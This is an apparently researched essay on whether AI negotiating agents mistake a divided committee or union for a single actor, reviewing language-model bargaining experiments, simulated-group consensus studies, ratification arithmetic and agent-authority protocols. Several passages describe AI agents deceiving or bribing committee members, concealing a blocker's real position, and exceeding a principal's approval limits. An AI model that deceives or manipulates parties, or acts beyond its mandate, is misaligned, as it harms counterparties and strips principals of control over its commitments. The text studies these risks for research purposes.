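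Another test is whether it matters which member of a couple receives the money. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit that went to mothers. A couple with one utility function and one budget should have spent the money the same way as before. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported that after the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. They concluded that couples did not simply pool their income. In 2005, however, Julie Hotchkiss reported a similar shift towards women's clothing among couples without children, who were not eligible for the benefit, so some of the change may have had other causes.

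### What a short negotiation lacks

These tests rely on spending data from many households over many years, during which prices changed for reasons unrelated to any one couple. The British study also used a policy change that moved money from one partner to the other. A supplier negotiating with one firm has only a handful of answers to its offers, and it chose those offers itself, often in response to earlier answers.

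The supplier may not have the right kind of answers to detect a cycle, in which the organization chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Votes between a single offer and no deal cannot form a cycle, so the supplier would have to ask the organization to choose between pairs of offers. Even a cycle would not show which department had voted for what.

The two settings also differ in how much people gain from misrepresenting what they want. A couple cannot make a supermarket lower its prices by refusing coffee for a week, so its purchases are a fair guide to its preferences. But a buyer negotiating with a supplier may turn down an offer it likes to get a better one, so the supplier's data can reflect the buyer's tactics as well as its preferences.

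Suppose three buyers each refuse to pay 90 for software but say they would pay 80. The first values the software at 82. The second values it at 120, but its board will not approve a software price above 80. The third also values it at 120 and is bluffing. The supplier cannot tell the buyers apart from these answers. To learn more, it could offer the software at 80 together with a separate support contract at 10 that is worth 4 to the buyer.

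| Buyer | Price of 90 | Price of 80 | Software at 80 plus support at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the software at 82 | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Has a board with a limit of 80 | refuses | accepts | accepts, if the limit covers only the software |
| Is bluffing | refuses for now | accepts | may accept |

Schelling recommends something like this against a committed opponent, because adding new subjects or replacing wages with fringe benefits gives the opponent a way out of its position. If the buyer accepted, the supplier would learn that the buyer has more to spend, but not whether the board exists. The supplier would still not know whether to insist on 90, which would work if the buyer is bluffing but lose the sale if the board exists.

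### Disagreement that changes during the talks

An outsider would learn less from additional answers if the other side's divisions changed during the negotiation. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) study a group that makes repeated offers to an outside party without knowing the least that party will accept. They find that this uncertainty can cause much of the disagreement within the group.

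An example with different numbers from theirs shows why. A buying committee makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to a supplier whose costs are equally likely to be 40 or 60. One member values the contract at 100 and wants to offer 60, because a certain gain of 40 is better on average than a half chance of gaining 60. Another values it at 70 and wants to offer 40, because a half chance of gaining 30 is better on average than a certain gain of 10. If they knew the supplier's costs, both would offer that amount. The supplier can therefore unite the committee by revealing its costs, without changing either member's valuation.

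Being in a group also changes which offer a person prefers. Suppose there is one contract this year and another next year, and everyone counts next year's gains at half their value. To learn the supplier's costs this year, the committee has to offer 50, because a supplier with costs of 40 would turn down anything less in the hope of getting 60 next year. If the committee offers 60, the supplier accepts regardless of its costs, and the committee learns nothing about them.

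In this example, a member values this year's contract at 80 and will value next year's at either 70 or 100, with equal chances. The colleague's valuation for next year has the same odds but is independent of hers. An offer of 60 guarantees her a gain of 20 this year. An offer of 50 gives her 15 on average but ensures that everyone will agree on the price next year. The table gives her total expected gain over both years.

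| Who sets next year's offer | Offer 60 this year | Offer 50 this year |
|---|---|---|
| She does | 33.75 | 32.5 |
| A colleague does | 31.9 | 32.5 |

If she will control next year's offer, she prefers to pay 60 now, but if a colleague will control it, she prefers the tougher offer of 50, because it protects her from a later decision she might dislike. Anesi and Buisseret prove more generally that, in their model, a member who expects not to control every future offer favours more aggressive offers than she would if negotiating alone. A supplier that knew her valuation exactly but thought she was in charge would make the wrong forecast.

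In their model, the group can also change how it makes decisions. Members who badly want an agreement worry that tough offers will end the talks, so they may hand control to a less eager colleague who would make generous offers if she no longer feared being overruled. Repeated changes like this eventually leave one member in charge of the negotiation. A supplier that had worked out a majority rule at the start would then be using the wrong rule, and a unitary model based on that one member would have become accurate.

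These results come from a model in which members can change their rules between rounds and each member knows how much a deal is worth to the others. Few committees meet those conditions, and complete control by one person may take a long time to emerge. Anesi and Buisseret connect their theory with experiments such as Bornstein and Yaniv's, in which groups bargained harder than individuals. But Bornstein and Yaniv used a single-round ultimatum game, which has no later offers to disagree about, so fear of future disagreement cannot explain their result.

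### Rules, records and public statements

A supplier can also look for evidence outside the talks. A union's constitution, a company's bylaws or a country's treaty rules may show who must approve a deal. Groups rarely rewrite these rules for one negotiation because the rules also govern their other decisions, so they are probably the evidence a negotiator can trust most. At Boeing, anyone who read the union's rules would have known that a majority against the contract was not enough to reject it. A representative, such as an AI agent, could present a written mandate at the start of the talks, but a group can more easily tailor that to the occasion.

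But a group may not follow its written decision rule. Schneider and colleagues report that European governments generally try to reach unanimous agreement even when the treaties allow a large majority to decide. An outsider who relied on the treaties would underestimate how much the governments in the minority get. Asking insiders can help, though they may not think in the terms a model requires. The experts in the European study did not easily recognize some of the concepts the models used.

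Voting records don't always show why members voted as they did. Schneider and colleagues suggest treating votes in the Council as strategic choices rather than as members' original preferences. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) raises the same difficulty for the American Senate. A senator may vote against an arms treaty because she distrusts the other country or because she wants to deny the president a victory, and her vote alone may not show which.

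A yes vote can be just as hard to interpret. Barack Obama won ratification of the New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons. A foreign government that saw only the final vote would have overestimated senators' support for the treaty itself. A supplier could similarly misread the voting record of a company's buying committee if one department had voted yes in return for a new hire.

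Public statements are the easiest evidence to find but often the least reliable, since speakers know that the other side is listening. A statement is more informative when it goes against what the speaker would usually want. Kreps and colleagues model a Senate in which most members do not know whether the foreign country will honour a treaty, while the president and a defence specialist do. A president who favours arms cuts in any case cannot reassure the other members, but a sufficiently hawkish specialist can, because the specialist would not support a deal that looked unsafe. This holds even if everyone knows that the president won the endorsement by conceding on another issue. Similarly, if the head of legal usually objects to new suppliers, her public support for a contract should count for more than support from a finance director who likes every discount.

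Statements of opposition are harder to judge because they can create the constraint they describe. Schelling observed that governments sometimes make public demands before a negotiation to arouse opinion at home and make it impossible to back down. A union leader who tells reporters in March that members would never accept 4 percent may be bluffing. But if members start to campaign on that figure, they could vote down the contract over it in May, even if the employer was right to ignore the statement in March.

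## Whether AI negotiators make the error

An AI agent that bargains with a union or a firm could read the same bylaws, voting records and press statements as a human negotiator. It is mostly unknown whether the agent would use them to predict how the members will vote, or would treat the other side as one person anyway. There does not seem to be a published experiment that tests whether a language model wrongly treats a divided counterpart as united. One may well exist, since so many researchers now test AI negotiators, but the evidence discussed here is indirect.

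In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to make this mistake about other states, seeing them as more centralized than they are and finding a plan in behaviour that came from accident or from officials who did not coordinate. He drew mainly on psychology and diplomatic history, so his claim does not provide an error rate to compare with an AI agent's.

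Language models might pick up the habit from their training text. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that business strategy researchers often treat a firm, however large, as an individual pursuing its own goals. Standard introductions to industrial organization, the economics of how firms compete, do the same in nearly all their models. But language models also learn from union histories, political reporting and complaints about committees, so their training text alone is a poor guide to how they will behave.

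### A vote among three groups

The closest thing to a direct test is a game in which an agent needs other groups' votes and can see exactly what each group would gain. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) had a language model play the representatives of three groups, instructing it each time to get the best payoff for the group it represented. One representative requests a plan, another (the proposer) chooses a single offer, and all three vote. If anyone votes no, every group gets a fallback payoff. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

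| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requesting group's representative vetoed the offer, so the proposer's group got 41. It could have had 57 from the other compromise, which would have benefited everyone.

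Most of the games went this way. The proposer, played by the model Qwen3-Next-80B, got a deal through in only 6 of 60 games, although it could see all the payoffs and was reminded that it needed three yes votes. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have proposed an acceptable plan about half the time. Ali also ran every game with a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, and the proposer then got a deal through in 31 of the 60.

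The same model voted sensibly in both versions of the game. It approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting group's representative rejected all 83 that would have lost the group points. It also cast all 12 deciding votes correctly in an earlier screening test. The model could evidently tell whether a group should accept a plan, but it seldom used that ability when choosing what to offer. The count may have helped only by giving it a simple rule, since any plan marked "3" would pass.

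These failures are consistent with the unitary error, but also with a proposer considering only its own group's payoff. In the game shown, the average payoff of the other two groups rises from 42 under the fallback to 52 under the proposer's plan, so a proposer that treated them as one party with that average utility would expect them to accept. A proposer that ignored them would make the same offer, because the plan gives its own group 77, the most it could get. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Ali designed all 60 games so that the proposer's favourite plan would benefit one other group and hurt the third. The three groups also took part in the negotiation as separate parties, whereas the members of a buying committee may never meet the supplier.

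In an earlier experiment, Ali varied the voting rule. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests, each with two final offers under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at some group's expense. Under unanimity, only 2 passed, because the proposers kept choosing plans that hurt at least one group. Ali later returned to the 12 unanimity games and gave the proposers a count of the groups that would gain, a reminder of the voting threshold, and an instruction to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. The number of proposers offering the compromise that helped everyone rose from 1 to 9, though Ali did not put these offers to a vote. A few lines of instruction may therefore correct much of the error. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Qwen3-Next-80B was among the strongest models available in 2026, and more capable models may not need the instructions.

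### Why most tests cannot reveal the error

Most tests of AI negotiators give each side one table of payoffs and close the deal as soon as the two agents agree. Liang and Xu, for example, judge agents by how often they reach agreement, how many rounds they need, and how much of the possible gain they capture, both before and after subtracting the cost of delay. The firms in their test have no members who might disagree, so one utility function describes each firm correctly.

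Suppose a test uses a buyer whose gains are the averages for the three-member buying committee. An agent that learns these averages will forecast the buyer's answers perfectly. If the experimenter replaces this buyer with the committee, and the committee decides by majority rule, the same agent will be wrong about offers A and B. The experimenter could not have predicted these errors from the agent's perfect score on the original test.

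In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited what agents learn about each other in two-sided talks. They had models from two families negotiate 160 times over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each side had a reservation value and a private table that divided 100 points among the issues. The researchers then asked a language model to read the transcripts and report what each partner wanted. They kept the transcripts fixed and varied one other thing at a time, such as the reading model's own payoffs, to see whether its answers changed.

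The model found the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large error, because the researchers had set every reservation value at 30 percent of the most that side could score. The model's stated confidence was only slightly higher when it had the top priority right (0.537 on average) than when it had it wrong (0.520).

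The researchers next gave the transcripts to a reader that had not taken part in the talks but had payoffs of its own. When those payoffs matched the partner's, the reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the reader's payoffs, the rate fell to 51.6 percent. The evidence about the partner was identical, so the 15.0-point difference came from the reader projecting its own interests onto the partner. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

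This audit could not detect the unitary error, because each side really did have one set of preferences. But it suggests that an agent trying to model every member of a committee might do so badly. An agent that predicts each of three members' votes correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all three right only about 51 percent of the time. Projection could also make the members look more alike than they are, if the agent filled gaps in its knowledge of finance, engineering and legal with its own priorities. Li and colleagues did not test this, and they used a single model to answer all the questions about the transcripts.

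Tests of AI in foreign policy leave the same gap. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI on foreign-policy tasks. Five covered real-world matters such as wargames and territorial disputes. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, in which one player makes every decision for a country, so no parliament can refuse to ratify a deal. Pozniak and Sania point out that real diplomats must work through domestic ratification and bureaucratic process rather than answer to "a single principal with a fixed utility function". They screened titles and abstracts of public research, so their count may miss relevant work, including any tests that governments keep secret.

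### Negotiations with more than two parties

Some researchers do require agents to satisfy several parties. In 2024 Abdelnabi and colleagues studied how language models negotiate when many parties with competing interests must agree, and later tests have made ratification harder.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), each party has a private threshold, and one party is a hidden blocker whose threshold is above the maximum score of 100, so no deal can satisfy it. The blocker is instructed to conceal this, and it has a public identity and a plausible list of priorities. Unlike the purchasing manager who invents a stubborn board, the blocker hides opposition that is real. An agent that mistakes it for a demanding but reasonable party could keep making concessions to win a vote it can never get.

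*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) copies the structure of negotiated rulemaking, an American practice in which a government agency has the affected parties negotiate a rule before adopting it. In one scenario, the parties have to settle five issues at once, and the industry is divided, so some firms may find allies outside it. If nobody formally accepts a proposal within 15 turns, the negotiation counts as a failure and the authority decides, even if the parties' proposals have converged.

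These tests resemble a committee vote more closely than two-sided bargaining does. But every faction speaks for itself, so the agents do not have to discover that the factions exist. A software supplier usually deals with one purchasing manager and must realize that finance, engineering and legal each have a say before it can ask what they want. The earlier hotel experiments did hide three people behind one side, but the opponents were pre-programmed bargainers, not language models.

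### Simulated groups that agree too much

An agent might try to forecast a committee's vote by having a language model play the members. Researchers have compared such simulated groups with real ones, mostly for other purposes, and the simulated groups are usually too united.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The puzzle shows four cards and asks which ones a person must turn over to check a rule about them. Shao created an agent for each participant, started it with that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1 percent ended with identical answers. The agent versions of these groups did so 85.2 percent of the time in a chat mode and 95.6 percent in a reasoning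 mode, gaps of 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points. A second comparison, based on the answers that people in 98 groups had submitted, gave gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 points.

The size of the gap depends on how one counts people who say nothing. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. The human consensus rate ranged from 24 to 57 percent, depending on how Shao treated the silent members. Silent members matter in ratification too, because a department head who says nothing in a meeting can still vote no.

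Shao also hid the agents' messages from each other. In chat mode, consensus fell from 87 to 31 percent, so those agents had mostly been talking each other into agreement. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 percent, so most of those agents would have reached the same answer alone. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7 percent of the time, but 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

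Unlike a logic puzzle, a contract offer has no correct answer. Shao ran a small test on a question of opinion, using classroom discussions in Japan about the ethics of AI in hiring, and got the opposite result. The agents held on to their starting opinions more than the students did. With only 20 students in five groups, this is weak evidence, but it shows that the direction of the error may depend on the subject.

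A much larger study of opinions supports the first result. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans, in groups of four, on 107 topics that people tend to disagree about. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale before and after talking with the other three. The spread of a group's ratings, measured by standard deviation, fell on average by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 when agents built on Llama-3.1-8B played the same people. The agents moved too readily towards the views of their conversation partners. Further training on the human conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, so a model can learn to preserve a group's disagreements.

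Too much agreement among simulated committee members can make a forecast either too hopeful or too gloomy. Suppose a supplier has a model play the committee as it discusses offer B, which helps finance and engineering a little but hurts legal a lot. The simulated head of legal might give in, and the supplier would then expect B to pass even if the firm requires unanimity. Or her objections might win over the other two, and the supplier would drop an offer that the real committee would have passed by majority vote.

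Language models can also make a group look too uniform without any discussion. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, had GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 3.1 answer questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration in the role of 395 kinds of American, defined by sex, race, education and religion. They then compared the answers with a real survey and found that the models underrepresented minority opinions within these groups. One possible explanation is that developers train models to give the most probable answer. Suppose a share p of a group holds a certain view, everyone else holds the opposite view, and the model expresses the first view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

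match(q) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A model that tries to match the opinion of a random member of a divided group does best by always giving the majority view. In a group that splits 60 to 40, this matches the member 60 percent of the time, while giving each view as often as members hold it matches 52 percent of the time.

This would be a serious problem when forecasting a unanimous vote. If each of three departments has an independent 70 percent chance of accepting an offer, "yes" is the best guess for each one, but the chance that all three accept is only 34 percent. An agent that combined its three best guesses would expect the offer to pass and be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

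The models' answers for large groups were also inconsistent with their answers for the smaller groups within them. When the description of a person covered only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly chose the most permissive position on abortion. When the description also included religion, it mostly chose to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, the results for the small groups have to add up to the results for the large ones. A supplier could get similarly inconsistent answers by asking a model what a firm wants and then what each of its departments wants.

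A model's estimate of how divided a group is depends a great deal on how the user asks for it. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, based simulated people on respondents to a Turkish survey and had each one choose separately among several options. On average, 69 percent of them picked the same one. When Özkan instead asked the model to estimate how the whole population would divide, the most popular option got only 36 percent. This comparison does not show which method is more accurate, but when checked against an election, the simulated voters gave the largest party 88.0 percent of the vote, although its true share was 42.6 percent.

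Asking the model for the whole distribution came much closer to the election result. Özkan attributes this to the model having seen the result in training. On survey questions, the method tended to overshoot, raising the spread of simulated answers from about half that of real people's answers to roughly 1.3 times as much. An agent using this method could overestimate how divided a committee is and make concessions to win votes it already had.

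### Estimating how many would say yes

Language models can be good at judging what share of a group would give a certain answer. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They checked each estimate against the judgments of at least 50 members of that group. A single model estimate was usually more accurate than one person's estimate, even if that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as good as asking three to five women directly and averaging their answers.

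This is stronger evidence against the supposed error than it may seem. When each person answers yes or no, the group's average answer is the share who would say yes, which is what an employer needs to know before a union votes. If a model correctly estimates that 40 percent of members would accept a contract, the employer can predict the contract's defeat without knowing much about any individual. A model that can make such estimates does not have to treat the union as one person.

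The result is less useful for a committee of three, since knowing that 60 percent of people in similar jobs would approve a contract does not show which department heads will. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or unusual groups, because the models were trained on less text about them, and one firm's buying committee is an extremely specific group. They say the full range of opinion within a group is harder to predict than its average. Their models sometimes did worse when they reasoned at length, apparently because they began to apply a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

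### From simulated groups to negotiations

None of the studies of simulated groups involved a negotiation. Their agents had opinions or answers to a puzzle, but nothing to lose by changing them. Agents with something at stake can behave differently. In Ali's games, no representative facing a loss approved the offer, although the other two groups wanted it to pass. If a supplier gave each simulated department its actual gains and losses, the departments might not drift towards agreement, but a supplier that knew those gains and losses would have little need for a simulation.

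Language models also don't seem to overestimate agreement in general. Every negotiation in *Mind or Message?* included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and the agents failed to settle on that outcome in 76.6 percent of their deals. Packages drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have included it about as often. So similar models can exaggerate agreement among people they imitate and overlook it between two negotiators.

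An agent may also be agreeable because its prompt tells it to be. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the ordinary parties' instructions describe them as pragmatic deal-makers who should take a good package "rather than gamble it away chasing perfection". Agents with such instructions will probably compromise more than the head of a real legal department, but the prompt causes this, so it may be weak evidence of how the model represents committees.

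It is also unclear whether a negotiating agent would simulate the other side at all. It might simply believe the purchasing manager when she says that everyone is happy with the offer. It could then make the same wrong forecast for a different reason, and a test of simulated groups would not reveal this. The result about Borda counts would not reveal it either, because that result concerns what a program recovers from recorded choices, not what an agent assumes about the people it is negotiating with.

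### An experiment with united and divided committees

A direct test would compare two buyers with the same average gain from each offer but different levels of disagreement among their members. The three-member committee could be the divided buyer. In the united buyer, each member's gain from an offer equals the committee's average, so everyone gains 3 from A, loses 1 from B and gains 2 from C. The last three columns of the table apply to the divided buyer under different ratification rules.

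| Offer | Supplier's profit | Average gain | United, any rule | Divided, majority | Divided, unanimity | Divided, finance decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +3 | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| B | 5 | −1 | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| C | 2 | +2 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Best for the supplier | | | A | B | C | A |

An AI agent negotiating for the supplier would make one offer in each game. If it relies on the average, it will offer A every time, and the committee will reject that offer in two of the four cases. If it takes the members and the rule into account, its offer will change from column to column. The last column is included to detect the opposite mistake, since an agent that becomes cautious whenever it hears about disagreement might offer C there, although the head of finance would have approved A.

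As in Ali's games, an agent might offer A only because A is the most profitable. To test for this, the experimenters could swap the supplier's profits from A and B in half the games. An agent that cares only about profit would then offer B to the united committee, which would refuse it, while an agent that relies on the average would still offer A. The experimenters could also ask how likely each offer is to pass. Ideally, they would ask a separate copy of the agent reading a frozen transcript, since the question might prompt the negotiating agent to think about the members.

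The games should also vary in what the agent knows. In some, it could see every member's gains and the ratification rule. In others, it would deal only with a purchasing manager who answers truthfully if the agent asks who has to approve the contract. If the agent chose well with full information but badly when it had to ask, its main weakness would be failing to ask. If it kept offering A to the divided committee even with full information, more information about the members would not be enough to correct the error.

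A second round would show how the agent explains a rejection. After a majority of the divided committee votes down A, the agent could spend the same amount on either technical support, which would win engineering's vote, or a discount, which would raise the average but win no votes. This would be an experimental version of the test Putnam proposed.

The experimenters could also let the departments pay each other in some games, so that the average gives the right forecast. An agent that had only learned to distrust averages would do badly in these games.

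Each game would need fresh numbers, because repeating one example would mostly measure how the agent handles that example. With 200 games of each kind, chance alone would seldom make the rate at which the agent offers A differ by more than about 10 percentage points between united and divided committees. People should play the same games. If Jervis was right, many of them will also treat the divided committee as more united than it is, so an AI agent that makes the error could still be no worse than the person it replaces.

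## What an AI representative should do when the other side is divided

Whoever sets up an AI agent to negotiate with a divided organization has to tell it how to deal with the division. One answer is to estimate how each member will vote and work out an offer's chance of ratification. The other is to stay out of internal politics and ask the organization's representative what she can agree to, what still needs approval, and who must approve it.

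### Calculating the chance of ratification

To model the members, the agent lists the people who must approve the deal and estimates how likely each is to accept a particular offer. It then applies the ratification rule to those estimates and compares offers by their value to its own side, taking into account the harm a failed vote would do.

Suppose the software supplier's agent thinks that finance would accept an offer with probability 0.9, engineering with probability 0.6 and legal with probability 0.5. If the votes are independent, the chance that all three accept is

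0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

Under majority rule, the offer also passes if exactly one department refuses. The three ways this can happen have probabilities of 0.27 (legal refuses), 0.18 (engineering refuses) and 0.03 (finance refuses), so the chance of approval is

0.27 + 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.75

The average of the three estimates is 0.67. An agent that took this as the firm's chance of accepting would be slightly too pessimistic under majority rule and far too optimistic under unanimity.

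Votes on the same committee are probably not independent. Suppose the firm is equally likely to have had a good quarter or a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which. After a good quarter, the chances that finance, engineering and legal accept are 1, 1 and 0.9. After a bad one, they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Each department's overall chance is the same as before, but they now tend to accept or refuse together. Or suppose the contract will create extra work for exactly one department, which will vote against it while the others vote for it. That department is finance with probability 0.1, engineering with probability 0.4 and legal with probability 0.5.

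| How the votes are related | Average chance | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 75% | 27% |
| All depend on the firm's last quarter | 67% | 61% | 46% |
| Exactly one department refuses | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The agent therefore needs some idea of why members might refuse, as well as how likely each refusal is.

To choose between offers, the agent can use

expected profit = P × v − (1 − P) × c

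Here P is the chance of ratification, v is the profit if the offer passes, and c is the cost if it fails, such as wasted preparation. Suppose the standard offer would earn the supplier 10. An improved offer with more liability cover would earn it 8 but raise legal's chance of accepting from 0.5 to 0.8. If the votes are independent, the improved offer passes 88 percent of the time under majority rule and 43 percent under unanimity.

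| Offer | Majority, failure costs 0 | Majority, failure costs 6 | Unanimity, failure costs 0 | Unanimity, failure costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| Improved | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The extra cover is worth offering if the firm requires unanimity, or if it decides by majority and a failed vote is expensive. If the firm requires unanimity and a failed vote costs 6, the standard offer is worse than no offer.

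The voting rule also affects whom to persuade. Under unanimity, raising legal's chance of accepting by 10 percentage points raises the chance of ratification by 5.4 points, while the same increase for finance raises it by 3 points. Under majority rule, persuading legal helps least, because the same increase raises the chance of ratification by 4.2 points for legal and by 5 points for either finance or engineering.

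Some concessions are safe even if the agent's estimates are poor. For example, the members of a buying committee usually all want a lower price, so a price cut may win votes and shouldn't lose any.

*Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) found that simulated teams did better when their members learned one another's preferences during the talks. This is some evidence that modelling a team's members is useful, but teammates could see reactions that an opponent could not. In Ali's games, which are closer to the supplier's problem, a count of the groups that would gain from each plan helped the proposer get many more deals approved. But that count came from known payoffs, and nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can do as well with its own estimates of how a real committee will vote.

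### Cost and false precision

A result such as 27 percent looks more exact than the guesses behind it. If the agent has overestimated each member's chance of approving by 10 percentage points, the true chance of unanimous approval is 16 percent instead of 27, and the chance of majority approval is 60 percent instead of 75. The audit by Li, Chen and colleagues showed that a language model's stated confidence may not reveal such errors. An agent can at least repeat the calculation with higher and lower estimates. If the same offer is best each time, the exact probabilities don't matter much.

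The estimates also take time and money, and sometimes they cannot change the decision. A supplier with only one offer to make needs to know whether that offer is worth the risk of failure, not the precise odds. *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016) found in simulations that the four team strategies from the hotel experiments did equally badly against an opponent that conceded very late. A supplier that plans to hold out until the deadline may therefore gain little from learning how the buyer's team makes decisions, though the study measured the team's results and not the opponent's.

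### Bargaining with factions

An agent that has worked out who would vote no can change a term that legal dislikes, which is ordinary bargaining and often the kind of help Sebenius recommends. It could also falsely tell engineering that finance has already agreed, or secretly pay the head of legal for her vote. The lie and the bribe would be wrong whatever model of the committee the agent used, but a detailed model makes it easier to choose whom to deceive or bribe.

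A harder case is an offer like B, which left finance and engineering each 1 unit better off and legal 5 units worse off. An agent that maximizes expected profit will tend to find such offers under majority rule, because it saves money by putting the losses on a member whose vote it doesn't need. The supplier can reply that the firm chose majority rule and that legal had its say. This is a fairly good defence if finance and engineering knew what the contract would do to legal and voted for it anyway. It is much weaker if the agent described the benefits to each of them separately and left out legal's losses. One practical test is whether the agent would let every member read what it told the others.

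AI agents could make this problem worse. A human negotiator has time to speak to only a few members of a union, while an agent could write a different message to each of 30,000 members. Even if every message were true, the members might end up with conflicting ideas of the offer and less trust in their own negotiators. Depending on the country, an employer that bargains directly with union members may also break the law.

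Modelling individual members also raises a privacy problem. A secret ballot protects workers from an employer who might punish them for voting no, and an agent that predicts each worker's vote weakens that protection. For a large group, the agent can avoid this by estimating only the share of members who would accept, but any useful forecast for a committee of three is about particular people.

Rewarding opposition can also create more of it. If engineering gets extra technical support after threatening to vote no, finance and legal have a reason to make the same threat next year.

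### Asking for a declared mandate

A supplier can ask the buyer's representative for a *declared mandate*, a statement of her authority and its limits. She might reply that she can sign contracts worth up to $50,000, that a majority of the committee must approve anything larger, and that the committee next meets on the 14th. The supplier then doesn't need to know that engineering and legal disagree. The statement is more reliable if it comes from the buying firm itself, since apparent authority cannot rest on a representative's word alone.

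If the representative is an AI agent, the firm could provide this information in a form that other software can check. The most widely supported standard for communication between agents, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), does not yet have a built-in field for it. Google released A2A in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that more than 150 organizations now support it. The protocol lets one agent delegate work to another without seeing the other's tools, memory or plans. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card has fields for the agent's name, provider, skills and security requirements, but none for the principal it represents, the limits of its authority or the people who must approve a deal. Developers can add these details through extensions, and an agent can require its partners to support them.

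A2A also lacks a standard way to report that a committee is still deciding. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists one pause for additional user input and another for authentication. A task can end as "rejected", meaning the agent decided not to perform it. If a buyer's agent used this label after a lost vote, the supplier could not tell an involuntary defection from a change of mind.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds bargaining rules to A2A. Its format has messages for making an offer, accepting one, and rejecting one and leaving the negotiation. A program between the two agents checks each message before passing it on. In the tests, two Llama models each bargained 30 times under each condition. Every negotiation in this format ended in agreement, while a few free-form conversations failed. The checks also made the results more consistent.

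The format has no message that means "accepted, subject to ratification", so each agent bargains as if it could close the deal alone. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language, so it would presumably miss a false claim that the board had set a limit. They also tested whether three agents could all agree on one way to divide five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. They suspect that the task was too hard for a small model, and they found a fault in their set-up, so the result is weak evidence about how agents handle decisions that must be unanimous.

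Designers of payment and identity systems have given more attention to authority. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user either approves an exact purchase or signs limits on what an agent may buy. If the user signs limits, the seller's software checks the purchase against those that apply to it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed mandate that lists what an agent may do, which actions need fresh human approval and when the mandate expires. Each message would also show whether the agent was acting within its mandate or a person had approved that specific action. Both designs suit an individual better than a committee, because AP2 refers throughout to a single user and *Agent Authenticator* has one approver sign the mandate.

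The closest match to group ratification is a design from the company ChainIT, described in *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The design records who may act for an organization, for what purpose, within what limits and with how many approvals. A counterparty could verify the relevant parts of this record without seeing the rest. Each human approval applies to one exact version of a transaction, so any material change requires a new approval, much as Putnam treats an amendment as a rejection. Blackburn, Hines and their colleagues are all ChainIT executives, and their paper describes an architecture for authorizing payments but does not report a trial with negotiating agents. Even if the system works as described, a record of how many approvals a deal needs does not show how likely the supplier is to get them.

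### How well agents keep to a mandate

A declared mandate is only useful if the agent follows it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents do, using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 bargaining scenarios. In one, an agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for a man called Ethan. It may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking him, must get his approval for anything above that up to $3,600, and must never agree to more. A program plays Ethan and answers the agent's requests for approval. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal (the person the agent represents) tightens the limit during the talks.

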